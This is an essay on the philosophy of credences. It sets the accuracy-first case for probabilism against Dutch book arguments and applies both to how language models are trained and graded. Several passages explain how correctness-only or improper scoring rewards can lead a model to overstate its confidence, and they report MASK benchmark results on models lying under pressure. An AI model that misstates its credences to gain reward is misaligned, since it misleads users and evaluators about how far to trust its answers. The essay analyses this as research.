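# Accuracy or usefulness: two justifications for a model's beliefs and what training on each does to its reports

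## What is a model's belief, and how can a report of it be graded?

Suppose a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a factual question and is 70% sure of its answer. The company that trains it can give it more reward the closer its stated probability is to the truth, or can reward it for what the answer achieves, such as a correct mark from a grader or approval from a user. Philosophers draw the same contrast when they ask why anyone should hold one degree of belief rather than another. The accuracy-first justification bases the norms of belief only on closeness to the truth, while the practical justification bases them on the actions and payoffs that beliefs lead to. The question is what each kind of reward makes a model report, and whether the report still matches what the model believes.

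### Credences, reports and scoring rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who says "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas", which reports a credence of 0.7. A report can differ from the credence. A salesman whose credence is 0.7 may report 0.9 to close a deal, and a grader sees only the 0.9.

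Philosophers use "accuracy" to mean how close a credence is to the truth value of a proposition, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Most machine-learning papers use the word to mean the share of a model's answers that are correct. "Success rate" is a better name for that share, because it can be high even when the model's credences are poor, as when a model gets 95 of 100 answers right but gives each one a credence of only 50%.

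A scoring rule is a function that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Write *r* for the reported probability of a claim, and let *x* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Two rules recur throughout the literature:

- Brier score: (*r* − *x*)², where lower is better.
- Log score: ln *r* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *r*) if it is false, where higher is better.

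The first comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They also warn that some authors treat a score as a penalty and others as a reward, so readers have to check the sign before comparing formulas.

What makes a rule hard to play is strict properness. Take the forecaster's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the forecaster's own credence. A rule is strictly proper if that expected score is best only when the report equals the credence. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. With credence *p* and report *r*, the expected loss is

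*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. At a credence of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1. The table compares these figures with those for three other rules. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The zero-one score is 1 if the forecaster gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, and 0 otherwise.

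| Report, at a credence of 0.7 | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) | Zero-one (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The log score is also strictly proper, but it gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject the linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal, since a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 does best under it by claiming certainty. They class the zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report of 0.7 gets the best expected score, but so does every other report above one half. Meteorologists call the average of the zero-one score the success rate. A model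 rewarded only for right answers is in much the same position as a forecaster graded by this score.

The guarantee covers only the expected score. Someone who is 70% sure of a falsehood still expects to do best by saying 0.7, and gets a poor grade for it. The argument also assumes a forecaster who wants only a good score. Philosophers disagree about whether a measure of accuracy has to be strictly proper.

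### Calibration and discrimination

A set of reports on many questions can be graded separately for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the reports are well calibrated, claims made at 70% are true about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of the first is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The usual measure of the second is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level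 and 1 is perfect.

A model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right could attach confidence to those 100 answers in at least three ways.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 on 50 answers, of which 45 are right; 0.5 on the other 50, of which 25 are right | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 on the first 50 and 0.8 on the other 50 | 0.195 | 0.74 | 0.219 |

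A model that always gives the base rate, 0.7 in the top row, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. Weather forecasters call a forecast based only on the historical record "climatological". Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning that the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. The overconfident model in the bottom row ranks its answers exactly as well as the model in the row above it, but its Brier score is worse than that of the top-row model.

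The Brier score reflects both qualities. In the general form given by Waghmare and Ziegel, the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes are to begin with. For the middle row that is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21, and for the bottom row about 0.049 − 0.04 + 0.21. A low ECE alone is weak evidence of good credences, because a forecaster that always reports the base rate can also have a low ECE. ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the predictions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. Others space the cutoffs evenly, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

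### What training rewards

Developers train a language model in stages, and three training signals matter here. The first is next-token prediction, which is used in pretraining. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, a loss function then penalizes the distance between those probabilities and a distribution that gives the actual next token a probability of 1, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual token, which is the log score with its sign reversed.

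Pretraining therefore applies a strictly proper scoring rule, but to forecasts of text. People write many false things, and a good forecaster of their writing will predict those too. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which was liable to say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after pretraining. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the second model rates highly. A stated probability affects this rating only to the extent that raters like or dislike seeing it.

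The third signal is the correctness-only reward, the usual choice in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) defines it as 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. Although this reward depends on whether the answer is true, it belongs on the practical side of the contrast because it rewards success and has no term for the credence.

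### Reading a credence off a model

Before grading or training a model's credence, a researcher has to choose how to measure it. Keeling and Street sort the methods into three kinds, using the question of who directed *Fight Club* as an example. The first is verbalized confidence, where the researcher asks the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed the film and records the answer it writes, such as "75%". The second is to ask for the director 100 times and count how often the model answers Fincher. The third is to ask whether the statement that he directed it is true or false, and read the probability that the network assigns to the token "True".

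Each method has a weakness. A model produces a verbalized number by sampling tokens, so the same question can get 75% on one run and 90% on the next. Counting answers depends on settings such as the temperature, which a user can change to make output more or less varied, and nobody supposes that this changes what the model believes. Token probabilities apply to particular strings of characters, not to the propositions that credences are about. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer in different words, so the probability of one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. They avoid this problem by having the model propose an answer and then measuring the probability it assigns to that answer being true.

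The method used to measure a model's confidence can change how well the model scores. Damani and colleagues put a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, through correctness-only training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The average probability of its answer tokens, for the same answers, reached 0.72. Both measures were badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.37 for verbalized confidence and 0.36 for token probability. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities to the model usually settling on an answer in its written reasoning before it reaches the answer line, where repeating the choice is nearly certain. The token probabilities still carried information about which answers were correct that the verbalized confidence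 lacked. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) likewise found that the choice probabilities a model states differ from those that its actual choices imply.

### Honesty, truthfulness and what counts as a belief

Evans and colleagues define an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, and a truthful system as one that asserts only what is true. A model with a false belief can therefore be honest but untruthful, and a model that tries to mislead may say something true by accident. A model that reports a probability of 0.7 is honest if its credence is 0.7, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" more broadly, to include truthfulness and calibration as well.

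Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the world without knowing what the system believes. They also see a loophole in rewarding honesty alone. If training rewards a system for stating a falsehood and punishes any mismatch between what it says and what it believes, the system can get the reward and avoid the punishment by coming to believe the falsehood.

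Testing for honesty requires a working definition of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't pressured to lie, if that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They ask for the fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. A separate prompt then gives the model a motive to say something false, and a statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the correctness of beliefs and −0.60 with honesty. These results show that a test of knowledge can't substitute for a test of honesty. They need not mean that scale itself makes models lie, and the researchers attribute differences in honesty largely to developers'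 design choices and fine-tuning.

MASK treats belief as all or nothing, but two other papers consider credences, or degrees of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden number from some of a model's responses and test whether it predicts the rest. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) recommends checking a stated probability against the model's decisions before treating it as a belief. In practice, then, a model's belief is the stable quantity that best accounts for its answers across neutral questions and, in stricter tests, its choices.

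Whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense is unsettled. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the simplest argument that they do, which is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and whatever knows something believes it. It also gives the obvious reply that people can learn from a store of information that itself knows nothing. Keeling and Street take scientists' talk of credences to refer to real mental states that help cause behaviour, and judge the evidence for such states inconclusive. Researchers can train a small classifier to predict from a network's internal activity, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This shows that the network carries information about truth, but not that it holds the information as a degree of confidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state should meet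 to count as a belief, and accepts that possibly no state in current models meets them. A scoring rule can grade the number a model states whether or not the model has beliefs, but calling that number honest requires a belief to compare it with.

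## What is the case that beliefs answer to accuracy alone?

Defenders of the accuracy-first justification try to derive the familiar rules for credences from the aim of being close to the truth, without appealing to bets or payoffs. Their main test case is probabilism, the claim that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. Under those axioms, a logical truth gets credence 1, a contradiction gets 0, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't breaks the axioms, because the two numbers should add up to 100%.

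The older objection to credences that violate the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, according to which a bookmaker could sell the person who holds them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, considered this a practical problem rather than a reason about belief, and set out to show that such credences are also less accurate than they could be.

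### The argument from dominance

The argument has four steps.

1. A person who is rational in matters of belief aims at accurate credences. The ideal is credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.
2. A number can express how far a set of credences falls short of that ideal, and any reasonable way of assigning the number meets certain formal conditions.
3. A theorem holds for every measure that meets the conditions. If a set of credences breaks the axioms, some rival set obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world. Decision theorists say that the rival dominates.
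4. It is irrational to keep a set of credences when a rival is better however things turn out. So rational credences obey the axioms.

In the rain example, we can measure inaccuracy by adding the Brier scores of the two credences. If it rains, the credence of 0.6 in rain is off by 0.4 and the credence of 0.6 in no rain is off by 0.6, for a total of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors are swapped and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, so the person can tell that these would be more accurate without knowing anything about the weather.

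We can see why this always works by plotting the two credences, *a* in rain and *b* in no rain, as a point in a square. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that add up to 1 lie on the diagonal between them. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual outcome. Moving the point onto the diagonal at a right angle brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, the score falls by (*a* + *b* − 1)²/2 whichever outcome occurs, which is 0.02 here.

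A point already on the diagonal can get closer to one corner only by moving away from the other, so no other point dominates it. The argument needs this fact too, because being dominated would be no special fault if every set of credences were dominated. But it also means the argument can't rule out any point on the diagonal, so credences of 0.9 and 0.1 pass the test as easily as 0.5 and 0.5, even when the sky is clear.

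Step 4 also faces an objection from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates theirs on the Brier score has a credence other than 0.7 in heads, so they can guarantee greater accuracy only by giving up the one credence that fits the evidence. Lowering the credence in tails to 0.3 would satisfy the axioms, but the new pair doesn't dominate the old one because it scores worse if the coin lands tails. Step 4 also assumes that holding a credence doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

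Most of the later work has gone into step 2. Joyce's 1998 paper placed six conditions on a measure of inaccuracy. One of them, convexity, requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either. Joyce's reason was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". If a step in some direction brings no gain in accuracy, a second step of the same size in the same direction shouldn't bring one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports Patrick Maher's objection that this reasoning supports only a weaker condition, that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two. Maher also proved that the weaker condition isn't enough for the theorem.

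By 2009 Joyce had conceded that the original conditions were not all well justified. His new version required that, under any acceptable measure, no rival dominate a set of credences that obeys the axioms, and he defended strict properness on similar grounds. Richard Pettigrew later argued that the measure need only be strictly proper and continuous, where continuity means that tiny changes in credence make only tiny changes in the score. The total need not be a sum of separate scores for separate claims, and the argument now depends mostly on strict properness. Pettigrew's proof had a flaw, but Pruss cites correct ones in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*.

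### Updating on evidence

Probabilism is about credences at a single time. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) used accuracy to justify conditionalization, a rule for changing credences. Under this rule, someone who learns that *E* is true, and nothing more, should give each claim the credence they previously gave it on the supposition of *E*. This credence is their old credence in the claim and *E* together, divided by their old credence in *E*.

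Greaves and Wallace imagine a person who knows that they will learn exactly one of several propositions, and who decides in advance what to believe in each case. Suppose the person is about to read a barometer and starts with these credences:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Barometer steady | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Their credence in rain is 0.5. They plan to move it to *a* if the barometer is falling and to *b* if it is steady. By their present lights the expected Brier score of the plan is

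0.4(1 − *a*)² + 0.2*a*² + 0.1(1 − *b*)² + 0.3*b*².

The first two terms equal 0.6 times the expected score of someone whose credence in rain is ⅔. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, *a* = ⅔ is best. The same reasoning gives *b* = ¼. Conditionalization prescribes these same values, and the plan that uses them has an expected score of 0.208. Ignoring the barometer gives a worse score of 0.25, as does overreacting to it by planning to jump to 0.9 or 0.1.

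This argument relies on a stronger principle than dominance, since the person uses their own starting credences to judge each plan by its expected accuracy. A person with foolish starting credences will plan to carry them forward. Some decision theorists also allow people to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow show that such risk-sensitive agents should plan to update by a different rule. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew (2020) avoid the appeal to expected accuracy by scoring the starting credences and the plan together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they show that anyone who plans to depart from conditionalization could have had other starting credences and another plan with a better combined score in every world.

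Both arguments again need a strictly proper measure of inaccuracy. If the person used the absolute difference between credence and truth value instead of its square, the best plan would be *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. They would plan to become certain of rain when the barometer falls, even though they expect a falling barometer to be wrong one time in three.

### The absolute-value measure

That unsquared measure, called the absolute-value measure, is the standard test of whether accuracy requires strict properness. For a single claim, it is the linear score turned into a penalty. Credence 1 in a truth gets no penalty, and the penalty shrinks steadily as a credence moves towards the truth value, so it looks like a measure of accuracy.

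Suppose an urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person with a credence of one third in each color misses by ⅔ on the color drawn and by ⅓ on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person with zero credence in every color misses by 1 on the color drawn and by 0 on the others, for a total of 1. The second person scores better whichever ball is drawn, even though only the first person's credences obey the probability axioms. This happens because lowering all three credences by the same amount adds that amount to the miss on the true color but removes it from the misses on both false colors.

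Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, varies the exponent to show how much depends on it. Raise each miss to some power, add up the results, and look for the credence that does best when a person has the same credence in every color. For the urn, Norton's formula gives these results:

| Exponent | Best equal credence | Sum over three colors | Score at that credence | Score at one third each |
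|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute value) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| 2 (Brier) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.343 | 0.370 |

Even an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01 breaks the link with the probability axioms. With 28 possible outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best equal credence is ¼ in each, which adds up to 7 rather than 1. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why the exponent 2, or some other strictly proper measure, captures accuracy when these others don't. They can't do this by assuming that credences should obey the axioms.

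### Replies from Joyce and Pettigrew

Joyce's direct answer in 2009 was that zero credence in every color is logically inconsistent, because it amounts to certainty that each color won't come up when one of them must. Norton replies that Joyce is reading the zeros as a probabilist would. In the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, a rival to probability theory, a zero can mean that nothing yet supports the claim, and zeros for every color express ignorance. But in the accuracy argument, 0 is the ideal credence in a falsehood, and a number that only records missing evidence is hard to grade against that ideal.

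Joyce also gave a more general argument based on objective chance. Any set of credences that obeys the axioms could match the real chances in some possible situation. A person who knew only those chances would have to adopt them as credences to be rational. If a measure gave some rival set a better score in every world, that person would have grounds to abandon the only rational credences without new evidence. A parallel argument supports strict properness. If the person expected some rival set to be at least as accurate as their own, they could permissibly switch to it, so their own credences would not be the only rational choice.

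This works well for the urn, where few people would fault a credence of one third in each color, but it is less secure as a general argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Hájek's objection that people also have credences about the chances themselves, and it isn't obvious that claims about chances have chances of their own. The objection might extend to claims in mathematics or ethics. In 2010, Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb also asked why only credences that obey the axioms should get this protection, when the dispute is about whether credences must obey them.

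Pettigrew's own argument relies on calibration. In 1926 Frank Ramsey wrote that if a man thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools, his best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is the proportion that are. Robbie Williams and Pettigrew turn this into a test for measures of accuracy. If each person has a single credence for every claim on a list, the most accurate person should be the one whose credence equals the share of the claims that are true. In the urn example that share is one third, so the absolute-value measure fails. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a continuous measure that adds up separate scores passes the test if and only if it is strictly proper.

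### Does accuracy alone support these replies?

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, think that Joyce's and Pettigrew's replies both bring in a second value. Joyce appeals to coherence or self-trust, since he faults people who, by their own credences, expect other credences to be more accurate. Pettigrew appeals to calibration, which can conflict with accuracy. In their example, one of two toadstools in a garden is edible. Bonnie has a credence of 0.5 that each is edible, while Clyde has 0.9 for the edible one and 0.2 for the other. Bonnie is perfectly calibrated, but Clyde is far more accurate, with a summed Brier score of 0.05 against her 0.50. Pettigrew answers that calibration is part of pursuing accuracy. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to accept the extra requirement.

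Daoust and Côté-Bouchard offer two alternatives to the Brier score for a single claim, with exponents of 3/2 and 3. Both give the best score to certainty in a truth and the worst to certainty in a falsehood, and both scores improve whenever a credence moves towards the truth. But if a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, the credence with the best expected score is about 0.84 under the exponent 3/2 and about 0.60 under the exponent 3. They suggest that the bolder rule (3/2) might suit stockbrokers and the more cautious one (3) doctors, much as teachers decide whether to penalize guessing on a test. A developer could likewise train a model on either rule, truthfully describe the reward as a reward for accuracy, and still teach the model to misstate its credences.

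Intuition doesn't settle the matter in favor of the Brier score either. Suppose three claims are true, and one weather channel gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 while another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would watch the second channel, but the Brier score favors the first, with a total penalty of 0.77 against 0.81. We can rank two credences in the same claim by which is closer to the truth, but that doesn't determine how much worse a large miss is than a small one, which is what strict properness constrains.

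Norton brings a charge of circularity. Let *g*₁(*x*) be the penalty for credence *x* in a true claim and *g*₀(*x*) the penalty for credence *x* in a false one. Strict properness requires

*x* *g*₁′(*x*) + (1 − *x*) *g*₀′(*x*) = 0

for every *x*, so the choice of one penalty fixes the other, apart from a constant. A penalty of *x*² for falsehoods forces (1 − *x*)² for truths. A penalty of *x*³ forces ½ − 3*x*²/2 + *x*³, and rules out the more obvious (1 − *x*)³. Statisticians designed rules of this kind to draw honest reports from people whose credences were already probabilities. For anyone else the rules reward a false report. If the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 weights the possible scores by those two numbers, the best thing to announce is 0.5 and 0.5. The guarantee of honesty that comes with a strictly proper rule therefore covers only forecasters whose credences obey the axioms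 to begin with.

Norton also holds that every proof of probabilism must fail, because its premises have to be at least as strong as its conclusion. But this is true of every valid argument, so it can't be a special fault of proofs of probabilism. It is harder to answer his narrower point that the reasons given so far for strict properness appeal mainly to people who already think of credences as probabilities.

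Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*. They doubt that accuracy is a numerical quantity at all. Decision theorists justify putting numbers on preferences by studying choices, including choices between lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, numerical utilities represent them, which makes comparisons of expected utility meaningful. The accuracy-first view leaves preferences out, so Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think it can't use this method.

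In one of Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's examples, Alison is right about President Taft's moustache and wrong about basic chemistry, while Bill is the reverse. Closeness to the truth doesn't determine whose beliefs are better overall, though a person's interests could. Counting the claims on which each person is more accurate can produce a cycle. Suppose three claims are all true. Alison's credences in them are ½, ¼ and ½, Bill's are ¾, ½ and ¼, and Carole's are ¼, ¾ and ⅜. Bill beats Alison on two claims, Carole beats Bill on two, and Alison beats Carole on two. Adding up scores avoids the cycle, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that it violates another of the axioms, and that giving every claim equal weight is itself a value judgment.

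The theorem holds for any fixed positive weights, even unequal ones, but the weights affect which alternative dominates. If accuracy about the claim that it will rain counts ten times as much as accuracy about the claim that it won't, then 0.5 and 0.5 no longer dominates 0.6 and 0.6, but 0.58 and 0.42 does. Aaron Bronfman used cases like this to raise a further objection, that if several measures are legitimate and each supports a different replacement, a person may have no clear reason to move to any of them. Pettigrew lets each person adopt any continuous, additive and strictly proper measure as their own. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler answer that a measure chosen to suit the person is really a preference, in which case the accuracy-first view becomes ordinary decision theory.

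### Infinite domains and committed opponents

The standard theorems cover only people who have credences in finitely many claims. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, regards this as a serious gap, because scientists routinely use probabilities over infinitely many propositions and the Dutch book argument already covers those. He proves a dominance theorem for domains of any size. It relaxes strict properness and continuity, but requires the inaccuracy of each set of credences that obeys the axioms to have an upper limit across all worlds. Finding good measures that meet these conditions is difficult. The simplest one gives 0 to every set of credences that obeys the axioms and 1 to every other set, which nobody would accept as a measure of accuracy. Nielsen gives a less trivial example but says he has not fully solved the problem. Pruss has proved that no strictly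 proper measure exists for probabilities defined on every subset of an infinite space.

Pruss also asks whom the argument should persuade in the finite case. He imagines an opponent of probabilism who already has an answer to the Dutch book. This opponent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, so they value a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and they value a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain at the same price. But they value the pair at $1, because it is certain to pay exactly that. They avoid the sure loss by valuing the tickets as a package.

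Now someone shows them that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a better Brier score whatever happens. The opponent agrees with Joyce that rational credences shouldn't give someone reason to replace them. But they think 0.6 and 0.6 is rational, so they conclude that the Brier score is the wrong measure of accuracy. Pruss shows that no measure can satisfy the opponent's version of Joyce's principle and also let probabilities dominate every other set of credences.

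The opponent can reject strict properness, or conclude that no good measure of accuracy exists where credences may break the axioms. They can also deny that every set of credences that obeys the axioms is rational, which is a premise of the usual case for strict properness. Pruss still gives the accuracy argument some weight. It is strongest for people who are sure that credences that obey the axioms are rational but are undecided about all others, because the conflict gives them a reason to think that the others are not rational.

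## What is the case that beliefs answer to action, and does it give different rules?

Credences also guide choices, as when someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella. The oldest practical argument, like Joyce's dominance argument, concludes that credences should obey the axioms of probability, but it relies on bets with a bookmaker rather than a measure of inaccuracy.

### The Dutch book

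The person with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 60 cents too. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so they get $1 back and lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1. They avoid a guaranteed loss only if their two prices add up to $1.

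The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the Dutch book argument to Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in 1926. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti identified a degree of belief with a betting quotient, which is the price of a ticket divided by its prize. According to the Dutch book theorem, if someone's betting quotients break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients is certain to lose them money. For example, someone who values a ticket that pays $1 if a logical truth is true at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1.

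Hájek, in a survey also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that this theorem isn't enough. If people who obey the axioms could also face a guaranteed loss, the theorem would give nobody a reason to obey them. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved the missing converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the betting quotients obey the axioms.

A similar argument supports conditionalization. In the earlier example, the person about to read a barometer has a credence of ⅔ in rain given that the barometer is falling. Suppose they plan to raise their credence in rain to 0.9 if it is falling. The bookmaker proceeds as follows.

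1. Before the reading, the bookmaker buys from them, for 66⅔ cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The sale is off if the barometer is steady.
2. The bookmaker also sells them, for 14 cents, a ticket that pays 23⅓ cents if the barometer is falling. Their credence in that is 0.6, so the price is fair by their lights.
3. If the barometer is falling, the bookmaker sells the rain ticket back to them for 90 cents, which is now their price.

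If the barometer is falling, their 23⅓-cent loss on the rain ticket cancels their win on the other ticket, leaving them down the 14 cents they paid for it. If the barometer is steady, the rain sale is off and they are down the same 14 cents. *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen, 1996) describes the usual objection that these bets rely on beliefs at two different times, and a person's beliefs on Monday need not agree with their beliefs on Wednesday. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt reply that the target is the person's plan for changing beliefs, which they have from the start.

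De Finetti had a second argument, which used a quadratic scoring rule instead of bets. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that both arguments lead to the same standard for credences, and give conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the quadratic one. In the rain example, the sure loss of 20 cents and the avoidable Brier penalty of 0.02 both disappear exactly when the two credences add up to 1.

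### Representation theorems

Ramsey also started a more general argument, about preferences of every kind. A representation theorem begins with constraints on preferences. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. (Someone who instead prefers C to A will pay a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, and will then have C again but be three fees poorer.) The theorem shows that anyone who meets the constraints chooses as if they had a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event, and always took the option with the highest expected utility. Hájek thinks this may make the Dutch book redundant. The stakes of the bets should be in utility, since money is worth different amounts to different people, but utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, which already supplies the probabilities.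 However, the theorem shows only that these probabilities fit a person's choices, and a further argument is needed to show that they are what the person believes.

### Imprudence or error?

Both arguments start from what people buy or prefer, but probabilism is about what they believe. Joyce therefore looked for a different argument in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*.

Even as practical advice, the argument is weaker than it looks. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their credences, and anyone who does can decline to bet. A generous bookmaker could also buy two tickets from the person in the rain example for $1.20, when that person will have to pay out only $1. One could argue from this that people should break the axioms, which Hájek calls the "Czech Book Argument". He avoids it by assuming that people accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly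 fair, so that people who obey the axioms take free money too.

A bet that is acceptable alone may be unacceptable alongside others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might gladly spend $2 on either of two betting tickets but refuse to buy both. Pruss's opponent of probabilism also relies on valuing bets differently together than alone, paying 60 cents for each rain ticket but only $1 for the pair.

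Suppose breaking the axioms did bring a real penalty. Hájek cites an example from David Christensen in which the "Bayesian Thought Police" torture everyone who breaks them. In that country, it would be unwise to have credences of 0.6 and 0.6, but the police haven't shown that anything is wrong with the credences.

Christensen (1996) tries to keep the Dutch book argument but remove its practical element. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Ramsey and de Finetti, that a degree of belief is simply a disposition to bet. A being with beliefs but no preferences would never bet on anything, yet if it were more confident in *P* than in "*P* or *Q*", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs. Christensen proposes a looser link between belief and betting, on which a credence of ⅔ "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of 2 to 1, even if the believer is too cautious to take it. If one set of beliefs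 sanctions several bets that together guarantee a loss, the fault is in the beliefs, and a person can find it by reasoning alone. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) extends this approach to representation theorems.

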